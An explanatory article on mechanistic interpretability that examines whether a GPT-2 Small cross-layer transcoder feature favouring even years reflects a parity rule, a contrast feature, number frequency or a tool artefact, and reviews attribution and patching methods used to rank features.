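# Parity computation and contrast features in language models: how to tell them apart

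## What parity is and what a feature in a language model is

Parity is the property of being even or odd. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers sometimes find a component inside a model that makes even numbers more likely to come next and odd numbers less likely. Such a component may compute parity, but it could also favour even numbers for other reasons. The central example comes from *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire studied GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. One component in that model makes even years more likely after odd ones, but it is most active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons".

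The field that looks for such components is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field's terms need explaining, but parity comes first because the word covers three problems of very different difficulty.

### Parity of a number, a sum and a string of bits

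The last digit of a whole number in decimal notation determines whether the number is even or odd. For example, 1,738 is even because 8 is even. A table that lists each of the ten digits as even or odd is therefore enough to classify any whole number.

The sum of two whole numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and even otherwise. For example, 36 + 59 is odd because only 59 is odd. If we write 1 for odd and 0 for even, the parity of the sum is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two parities, since XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing the parity of only one number doesn't help predict the parity of the sum. This is also why a network needs an intermediate step to compute XOR and cannot do it by comparing a weighted sum of the two inputs with a threshold.

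The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is whether the number of ones is even or odd. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any one bit changes the parity. Engineers use this to detect transmission errors by adding an extra bit that makes the number of ones even, so that a single corrupted bit makes it odd. It also means that computing parity requires every bit. On random strings of twenty bits, a process that uses nineteen and ignores the last will be right half the time, the same as guessing.

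The parity of a number is easy to confuse with the parity of its bits. Three is odd, but in binary it is 11, which has two ones and therefore even parity. A model that correctly completes years with even or odd numbers has worked only with last digits, so its success is not evidence that it could compute the parity of a long bit string.

### Tokens, layers and logits

GPT-2 and most of its successors are transformers, a type of network that processes text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models, which gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. A model with this tokenizer receives "738" as a single symbol, with no separate last digit to inspect. If the model treats 738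 as even, it does so because training has associated this particular token with being even, or with something correlated with it.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) summarizes the steps that follow. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so a prediction at the end of a sentence can depend on a year near its start. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and because it is a sum, they can separate it into the contributions of earlier components.

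After the last layer, the model turns the running total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. A component that adds the right vector to the residual stream can raise the logits of "12", "14" and "16" together and leave those of "13" and "15" unchanged.

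### Features and the tools that find them

Many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) from the AI company Anthropic, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead of examining single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and affects later computation. Some features are easy to describe by what activates them, such as a particular word, and these are common in early layers. Others are easy to describe by the tokens they promote, and these are common in late layers. Describing a feature as favouring even numbers covers only its output, not what activates it.

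Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network trained to rebuild a model's activations (its internal values on a given input) from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. The labels given to these features need careful interpretation. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one from layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, out of 32,768 in its dictionary, as "references to odd and even numbers", a description written by another language model. Even if accurate, the description identifies a topic and doesn't suggest that the feature classifies numbers. A feature that is active wherever a text discusses oddness and evenness might respond the same way to 14 and 15.

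An SAE breaks down a model's activations at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, also using a few active features. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. In GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a transcoder feature that responds to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames. In another model, they examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. This suggests that transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features.

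Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders tend to represent the same feature again at successive layers, whereas a CLT can represent it once and still capture its effects on later layers. Goodfire used a CLT to find its feature in GPT-2 Small.

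All of these are approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, from a set that left out the easiest cases. The same activations can also be broken down into features in more than one way, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Barez and colleagues list as a known failing of SAEs that their features change with the random starting point of training.

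### Three claims about a model and parity

When a feature favours even numbers, people may have any of the following in mind:

- The feature changes the parity of the output.
- The model's activations contain parity.
- The model computes parity and uses the result.

A toy example distinguishes these. A tiny model receives two whole numbers and outputs a third, and the question is what it does with the parity of the sum of its inputs.

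Suppose the toy model has one feature, always active, that adds 1 to the logit of every even number. If 20 and 21 would otherwise have tied, 20 is now about 2.7 times as likely as 21. Removing the feature restores the tie, so an experiment can show that the feature changes the parity of the output. But the feature is equally active for the inputs 3 and 4, whose sum is odd, and 3 and 5, whose sum is even. If nothing else in the model differs between odd and even sums, its activations do not contain the parity of the sum.

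A different version of the toy outputs the larger of its two numbers. It also contains a value that equals 1 when their sum is odd and 0 when it is even, but no later part of the network uses that value. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained to recover a property from a model's activations) would recover the parity of the sum every time, yet deleting the value would not change the toy's output.

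A toy model computes parity and uses the result if its parity value feeds into the output, making even numbers more likely when the value is 0 and odd numbers more likely when it is 1. If an experimenter flips the value by hand, the output switches between even and odd. This has to happen for every pair of inputs, because a parity rule must hold across the whole range.

Goodfire describes a similar case in a real model, a second GPT-2 feature that is active mostly on input years ending in 1 and promotes numbers ending in 2. On those years it behaves as a parity feature should, promoting even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, though, it is most active just before a 2, as in numbered lists and dates. A learned association between 1 and a following 2 would explain this at least as well as a rule about odd and even.

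Studies since at least 2020 have found that a model can contain information it does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data arranged so that a chosen linguistic property could not help. Probes still recovered the property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth. Removing the directions they had found for depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced it by about 97 percentage points.

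The removal experiment shows only that those models did not need depth in the form and place in which the probe found it. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the values that steer attention, and found that both depth and the distance between brackets played a part there. A negative result about parity should be read just as narrowly.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, which limits what a positive result can show. If removing a component changes the output, the component is relevant, but the same change may fit several accounts of what the component does. The always-active feature in the first toy example passes any test of relevance but contains no parity rule. Interpretability doesn't establish a feature's role either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that an SAE feature can be perfectly interpretable yet useless for the model's task.

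### Four explanations of a preference for even numbers

Suppose, then, that a feature raises the logits of even numbers. There are four main explanations, and each would need its own kind of support:

- It applies a parity rule. In favour: its effect depends on the parity of the input across the whole range of numbers, and reversing that parity inside the model reverses the effect.
- It marks a context that calls for an opposite, which would make it a contrast feature. In favour: it is strongly active between the halves of pairs that have nothing to do with numbers, such as "right or wrong", and weakly active among numbers where no contrast is in play.
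- It reflects how often even numbers occur in text. In favour: it promotes the commonest numbers most, whatever the input.
- It is an artefact of the tool. In favour: it disappears when researchers retrain the tool or switch to another, or the original model fails to respond to interventions as the feature predicts.

Frequency is a serious candidate because a model could learn that even and odd numbers appear at different rates without learning any rule about parity. Fu and colleagues counted number tokens in a large collection of web text, without using a model, and found that the counts vary in regular cycles of 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of 2 means that even and odd numbers differ in overall frequency. Every multiple of ten is even, so people's preference for round numbers would be enough to make even numbers more common.

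Interpretability tools can also produce features that are clear and predictive but have no counterpart in the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a transcoder trained to imitate a very small network that only computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. When one particular example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature dedicated to that example, though the network has no such feature. This happened because the transcoder's training rewards having few active features, and the dedicated feature could replace three ordinary ones. Olah presents the result as preliminary.

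These explanations can also combine. A feature might mark contrast in general and favor even numbers because they are common. A single CLT feature would rarely implement a whole parity rule, because its decoder vectors are fixed. Whenever it is active, it pushes the same tokens in the same direction, and only the strength varies. A feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones could therefore be at most half of a rule that switches parity. Some other part of the model would have to promote odd numbers after even ones.

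## The GPT-2 feature that promotes even years and fires between opposites

Goodfire found this feature while testing whether a CLT would recover a mechanism that others had already partly worked out by hand. Its researchers were not looking for parity, and the task they chose was one in which GPT-2 Small compares two years.

### The greater-than task

The model receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must supply the last two digits. Any number above 32 makes sense. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built thousands of these sentences from 120 nouns that can have a duration. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 treats as a single token, so that the last two digits were always a separate token.

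Across 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 gave the years after the start year 81.7 percentage points more total probability than the start year and all earlier years combined. Hanna and colleagues call this gap the probability difference. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in the training text.

They used path patching to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on the same sentence with the start year changed to end in 01, and fed the result into one connection while the rest of the model processed the original sentence. A component that normally promotes years above 32 will then promote years above 01, and the probability difference falls. The experiments identified a few attention heads, which carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (GPT-2 Small has twelve layers,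 numbered from 0), which compare years with it. When only these parts and their connections received the real year, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its original probability difference. When everything except them received it, the difference dropped to −36.6%.

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside the layer 10 MLP. Most of its 3,072 neurons made almost no difference to the task. The ones that mattered each promoted some years and suppressed others. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits, and the right pattern changes with the start year. Adding together the ten most important neurons roughly produced the right behaviour, suppressing earlier years and promoting later ones.

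GPT-2 also uses this mechanism on prompts where it is inappropriate. When a prompt gives 1732 as the year a war *ended* and leaves the start year to be completed, the model still predicts years after 1732. When Hanna and colleagues gave it the sequence 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, it spread its predictions roughly evenly on both sides of 1703 instead of settling on 1705. That spread could still favour odd years over even ones, so it is not evidence about parity either way. It does show that the mechanisms active in this model on a given prompt may not suit that prompt.

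A year later, Dunefsky and colleagues analyzed the layer 10 MLP with a transcoder. They ran all 100 prompts with start years from 1700 to 1799 and picked the features whose activation varied most. The top features were easier to describe than neurons because each was active for start years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow. A handful of them recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Oddly, performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature on their list, which promoted all years about equally. So a feature can vary a lot across the task's prompts, and therefore rank highly, without helping with the task.

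### Goodfire's replication

Goodfire's list of publications dates its study to June 11, 2025, and credits it to "Loeffler et al.", but other papers cite it as Merullo et al. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) names the study's seven authors in its reference list: Jack Merullo, Connor Watts, Max Loeffler, Liv Gorton, Elana Simon, Tom McGrath and Owen Lewis.

Goodfire trained its CLT on 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT has 49,152 features for each of GPT-2's twelve layers, or 589,824 in total, of which 79 are active on average. Its token accuracy is 59%, which Goodfire describes as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose method it followed.

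The researchers chose features using a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They built its attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens, they kept the 16 features that contributed most, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates.

Next came an input sweep, which means running one template with every possible value in a slot. Here the slot was the start year, giving about 100 prompts. For every start year, they calculated how much each feature directly adds to the logit of each two-digit completion. They plotted the results as a heatmap, with a row for each start year and a column for each predicted year. They also collected each feature's top-activating examples, the passages of ordinary text on which it is most active. Finally, they selected by hand the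 features that seemed clearest or most interesting. These are the nine they describe:

| Feature | Start years that activate it | Predicted years it promotes | Ordinary text where it is most active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Above 12, especially above 60 | Later years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | Little variation | Above about 15 | Before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
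| 451291 | Some but not others | Mainly above 39 | Before larger numbers in a series |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Before larger numbers, within the same range |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Around 11 | Before numbers under 30, in many settings |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range | Before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers | Between the halves of contrasting pairs |
| 456115 | No restriction described | Multiples of 5 | Mostly punctuation near a 5 |
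| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 | Just before a 2 |

Several of these features would not, on their own, help the model choose a later year. Feature 402486 ranked 14th of 137 even though it promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. Goodfire acknowledges that the overall picture is less clean than the one Hanna and colleagues found.

### Feature 399423

Feature 399423 raises the logits of even years and lowers those of odd years when the start year is odd. It ranked 6th of 146 features by its contribution to the logit of "20". Goodfire doesn't state the feature's layer but places Feature 425104 in layer 8, so 399423 is also in layer 8 if the features are numbered consecutively through the layers.

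The feature is most active on the word just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong". Its top-activating examples have nothing to do with years. Goodfire concludes that the feature encodes a general idea of "conceptual opposition or parity", and that moving from an odd number to an even one is an instance of this idea. On this reading, the model uses the feature in any text where an opposite should come next.

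Two months later, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review that all seven Goodfire researchers co-wrote, summarized the same finding. It describes the feature simply as a "parity detector" and does not mention the contrasting pairs, so someone who read only the review would think the feature is about numbers.

For Feature 475549, the sweep and the examples both point to the number 2. The match is looser for Feature 456115, since only some of its top examples are clearly connected with the number 5. For Feature 399423, by contrast, the sweep involves only numbers and the quoted examples involve none. The researchers connect the two through their own idea that odd and even are opposites, as right and wrong are. They may be right, but neither the sweep nor the examples test this idea.

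### Why the heatmaps and the examples disagree

Goodfire reports that heatmaps and top-activating examples disagreed for many of its features. The examples for Feature 425104 suggest that it depends on earlier dates in the passage, but its heatmap looks much the same for every start year. The heatmap for Feature 349410 is blank except for start year 11, but in ordinary text the feature is active after many other numbers. Goodfire says the reason is unclear. It suggests that heatmaps show each feature in isolation and so miss interactions between features, and that the technique, which was designed for transformers, may not carry over to CLTs.

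Part of the disagreement may have a simpler explanation. A CLT feature's decoder vectors are fixed, so the rows of its heatmap all have the same pattern and differ only in strength. The pattern can't change sign either, because the activation function Goodfire used doesn't allow negative activations. So it isn't surprising that the heatmap for 425104 shows no boundary that moves with the start year, whatever its top examples look like.

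For Feature 349410, the template is the more likely cause. A hundred sentences about a war cover only a tiny part of the text in which a feature might be active, while top-activating examples come from all of it.

This way of reading a heatmap separates two questions about Feature 399423: what it adds to the output and what activates it. The even and odd columns show what it adds to the output. The odd rows show what activates it, as do the phrases "pros and cons" and "right or wrong". An explanation has to account for both, and could easily account for only one.

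### What the study could not have found

The greater-than task doesn't require parity. If a war began in 1711, then 1712 and 1713 are both correct end years. *The Circuits Research Landscape* calls promoting even years a "seemingly inappropriate heuristic for this task". It would also be fairly harmless, because even and odd years are about equally common on both sides of the start year, so promoting even ones would leave the probability difference almost unchanged. The feature's high rank for "20" means that it contributes to that token, not that it helps the model compare years.

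The choice of prompt matters more because 1711 is odd. A feature that is active only after even years would have had an activation of zero on the selection prompt and could not have entered the graph. Goodfire's procedure would therefore have missed the other half of a parity rule if GPT-2 has one, so its absence from the nine features is no evidence against such a rule. Repeating the selection with 1712 would be an obvious and easy check.

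Goodfire lists the single prompt among its limitations and suggests that combining several prompts might filter out distracting features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes an attribution graph as an "execution trace", which can show how a model handled one input but not, directly, what it would do with others. The sweep partly fixes this by covering a century of start years, but it uses only one sentence about one war and tests only features that the 1711 prompt had already identified.

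Goodfire also doesn't describe any intervention on Feature 399423. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present interventions as the step after finding and labelling a circuit. Researchers change the feature's activation, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Without this step, the heatmap shows what the feature contributes according to the CLT, but not whether GPT-2 would favour even years less if the feature were removed.

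### Features for opposites in other models

Goodfire's reading is appealing largely because researchers have found features for opposites in other models and have intervened on them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and made an attribution graph for each prompt. The graphs had a similar structure, in which some features represented the word to be reversed, others tracked the language, and a group in the middle layers represented the operation of taking an opposite. These antonym features were active at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages,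 but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

The researchers then tested the label by suppressing the antonym features and activating synonym features in their place, which they had found with an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". In each of the three languages, the model answered with a synonym in that language. Features that promote "large" became less active, while those earlier in the circuit did not change. In separate experiments, the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" and got opposites of "hot", and they changed the language of the answer while leaving the rest unchanged. So the operation, the word and the language are at least partly separable inside this model.

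The evidence has limits. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as they were on their own prompt before the answer changed, and the main experiment set them to six times that level. The step from the antonym features to "large" also seems to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and attribution graphs of this kind don't show such changes. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a list of top-activating examples, because it would probably have failed if the label were wrong.

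Earlier work had reached a similar result without a CLT. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, prompts containing several pairs of opposites. They averaged the outputs of ten attention heads over these prompts and summed the averages. Adding the resulting vector made the model produce opposites in unrelated text. For prompts of the form "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", it raised the share of answers containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, it raised the share from 2.4% to 52.7%. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests a newer way of extracting such vectors on GPT-J and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with antonyms among the tasks.

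All of these models are much larger than GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. The closest comparison in size is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for which Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained twelve-layer GPT-2-style models on five languages. One of their prompts asked for the opposite of "men". They found clusters of features shared between languages in the middle layers, as in Haiku, but their experiments changed the language of the output, not the operation. These results make it plausible that a model as small as GPT-2 has a feature for opposites, but they don't establish it.

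The antonym features in Haiku are not about numbers. They work together with features for a particular word, which determine the opposite that the model produces. If GPT-2 treated "even" as the opposite of "odd" in the same way, it would need to represent that 11 is odd and combine this with the antonym operation. Feature 399423 adds directly to the logits of even numbers whenever it is active, including after "pros and", where a number isn't expected. That makes it less like a general operation than Goodfire's description suggests.

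Features with opposite functions can respond to overlapping contexts, which is another reason for caution about the word "opposition". A feature's encoder vector determines when it is active, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the encoder vectors of their synonym and antonym features pointed in partly the same direction in every pair. "Pros and cons" and "right or wrong" are contrasts, but they are also stock phrases and pairs, and feature 399423 might respond to any of these properties. To find out, one would have to compare its activity on phrases like "salt and pepper", which are pairs without being opposites.

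### How the four explanations fare

A parity rule fits the sweep best. GPT-2 receives "11" and "37" as unrelated tokens, so if the feature really is active after odd years across the century and not after even ones, its input must contain something that odd numbers share. The model would only need to have learned which last digits are odd. Ordinary text is evidence against this explanation, because a feature that switches parity should be most active among numbers, and this one is most active in phrases without any. It would also cover only half of the rule, the switch from odd to even.

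The contrast explanation accounts for the top-activating examples but doesn't seem to fully account for the years. The prompt "from 1711 to 17..." does stop between the two halves of a range, but a prompt about 1712 stops in the same place. If the feature marked only that a second half is coming, it should be just as active after even years as after odd ones, and the heatmap suggests that it isn't.

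One way to repair this is to suppose that pairs of numbers in ordinary text tend to start with an odd one, as in "1 and 2" or "3 or 4". A feature for the second half of a pair could then have learned to be more active after odd numbers and to promote even ones, without using a parity rule or representing odd and even as opposites. This is a conjecture, and Goodfire doesn't discuss it. If it is right, the effect should be strongest for small numbers that people often pair and weaker for a start year like 1787, which a parity rule would not predict. Counting number pairs in web text would also test the premise.

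Frequency can explain which years the feature promotes (the columns) but not which start years activate it (the rows). Even numbers are probably more common than odd ones in the training data, and the same study found a feature that promotes multiples of 5, which fits the cycles of 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues counted. But promoting common numbers would help a model after any start year, so if frequency were the whole explanation, the feature would be about as active after 1712 as after 1711. Frequency may well be part of the explanation, by making even numbers easy for a feature to promote.

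The possibility that the feature is an artefact of the CLT is the hardest to judge, because all of Goodfire's evidence about the feature comes from one trained CLT. *The Circuits Research Landscape* attributes the narrow input ranges of some features in the study to how sparse transcoders learn, and reports that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth internal representation of numbers into many separate pieces. A feature active for odd years might be one such piece. But an artefact of this kind has no obvious reason to be active in "pros and cons".

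Few groups have trained CLTs, and in August 2026 *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* listed the Goodfire study as one of a small number of applications. Draye and colleagues trained another CLT for GPT-2, with half as many features per layer as Goodfire's, and illustrate their software with GPT-2's attribution graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. Running Goodfire's sweep and this prompt through the same CLT would show whether any feature is active in both.

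## How features are ranked by their effect on an output

Feature 399423 became a candidate in Goodfire's study because it was one of the largest contributors to a likely next token. The meaning of that rank depends on how researchers calculate contributions and which output they choose. The calculations have known errors, but the choice of output matters more for parity because the logit of one even number is a poor measure of a preference for even numbers.

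### Logit attribution

Logit attribution is the amount a feature directly adds to or subtracts from the logit of a given token. For a CLT feature, Goodfire calculates it in three steps:

1. Add up the feature's decoder vectors, one for its own layer and one for each later layer.
2. Multiply the sum by the feature's activation on the prompt.
3. Take the dot product of the result with the token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to turn the residual stream into that token's logit.

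A feature adds a × (d · u) to a token's logit, where a is the feature's activation, d is its summed decoder vector and u is the token's unembedding vector. The dot product is large when d and u point in similar directions. If d · u is 0.3 for the token "20" and the feature's activation is 4, the feature adds 1.2 to the logit. This multiplies the odds of "20" by about 3.3 relative to any token whose logit the feature doesn't change.

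Goodfire's formula leaves out the normalisation that GPT-2 applies just before it computes logits. Apart from fixed adjustments that researchers can build into the unembedding vectors, this step divides every contribution at a position by the same number. Leaving it out therefore doesn't change the ranking within one prompt, but values from different prompts are not quite comparable.

A bigger limitation is that logit attribution measures only direct effects, so it is good at finding the last step of a computation but can miss all the earlier ones. Suppose one feature is active after odd years, and its only effect is to activate a second feature that promotes even numbers. The first feature has a logit attribution of zero for every number, even though it distinguishes odd from even.

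### Edges in an attribution graph

An attribution graph includes the earlier steps. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the CLT does not reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature to a target as the source's activation multiplied by a weight. The weight is the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, which can stay at one token position or pass through attention heads to a later one.

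A transformer isn't linear, so these routes exist only after some simplification. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators for the given prompt, and replace the MLPs with the CLT features. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions, and the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

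The frozen values come from one prompt, so an edge in the graph for 1711 may have a different strength, or be missing, in the graph for 1712.

### Indirect influence and pruning

To measure a feature's effect through all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. Each edge is then a share of its target's input. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the shares that arrive through paths of two edges, A³ those through paths of three, and so on. The total is

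B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model.

In the example above, suppose the odd-year feature supplies half the input to the even-number feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the logit of "20". The odd-year feature then has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on that logit, despite having no edge to it.

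Each node's final score is its influence on the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Pruning keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total score, then does the same for the remaining edges with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, and they make a large difference. For one prompt about an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no effect.

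The influence score has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change better than direct edges to the output did, and direct edges predicted it better than activation alone. For pairs of features, influence also had a correlation of 0.72 with how much removing one feature changed the other's activation.

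Goodfire selected 16 features for each of ten tokens by their direct edges, using only features at the final position, as logit attribution requires. A cut-off of 16 may still catch most of the direct effect. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ranked SAE features by their effect on grammatical classifiers, found that a few dominated, followed by a long tail, and kept the top 32.

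Ranking by total influence would have been better for finding upstream features, but not for recognising parity. Total influence uses the absolute value of each effect, so a feature that lowers "20" can score as highly as one that raises it. A parity feature affects even and odd numbers differently, and the influence score can't show that difference.

### Attribution patching, integrated gradients and RelP

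A different family of methods starts from activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure the change in some output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the output is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For parity, a natural pair would be the same prompt with 1711 and with 1712.

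The experiment requires a separate run for every component, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of features. Three approximations are much faster:

- **Attribution patching** multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that activation on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give estimates for every component at once.
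- **Integrated gradients** averages the slope at several points between the two activations. Marks and colleagues use ten, at a correspondingly higher cost.
- **RelP**, short for relevance patching, replaces the slope with a coefficient from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat attention patterns, normalisation and the curved part of each activation function as constants. This is close to the freezing in an attribution graph, and the cost is the same as for attribution patching.

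The gradient and RelP can differ, as they do for a toy component whose output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 3, the gradient is zero, but RelP's rule for activation functions holds the ratio of output to input fixed at one third.

| Change in input | True change in output | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten points | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
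| From 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Attribution patching completely misses the effect of the large change because the slope at the starting point does not reflect it. RelP calculates that effect exactly but also assigns an effect to the small change, which has none. Integrated gradients is roughly right for both changes and would be more accurate with more points.

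In real models, RelP can approximate activation patching much more accurately than attribution patching does. Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

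But that result is for the outputs of whole MLPs. For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects. It is therefore probably accurate for a feature in the later layers of GPT-2 Small.

Comparisons on full tasks are also closer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests how well each method finds the parts of a model needed for a task. Attribution methods were among the best, along with methods that learn which parts to keep. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added RelP to this benchmark for Llama 3.1. The score measures how much the selected parts' behaviour differs from the full model's, so lower is better. RelP and attribution patching both averaged 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients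 averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74.

RelP did better in Arora and colleagues' own tests on subject-verb agreement, where they ranked individual neurons. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and RelP beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting with a tenth of the backward passes. I take these results to mean that no method is best in every setting, but that RelP offers the best balance of accuracy and compute for ranking small units.

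Methods that perform about equally well can still select different components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied RelP and a version of integrated gradients to five models on six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36. Their selections for the same task overlapped less than integrated gradients' selections for two different tasks. If Feature 399423 ranked 6th by one method, it could rank quite differently by another.

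For CLT features, activation patching may itself be a poor standard. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several rankings of these features, including RelP, and reports that removing a single feature usually had no measurable effect because other features compensated for it. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone. The gradient-based rankings differed for small sets of features and converged for sets of 400 or more.

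*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines the method's fast estimates with a few real experiments. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores through training instead of deriving them from a formula. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the MIB benchmark, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

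The choice of method makes little difference to the direct effect of a CLT feature on a logit, which is already linear once the final normalisation is frozen. The methods give different estimates for effects that pass through later layers. Even a perfect estimate of those effects would leave open the choice of output.

### Why a high rank for "20" is not enough

A model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The ratio of the probabilities of "20" and "21" is e raised to the difference between their logits. If a feature adds 3 to both logits, the difference stays the same, and so does the ratio. The feature makes both numbers more likely relative to words, but it doesn't affect how likely they are relative to each other.

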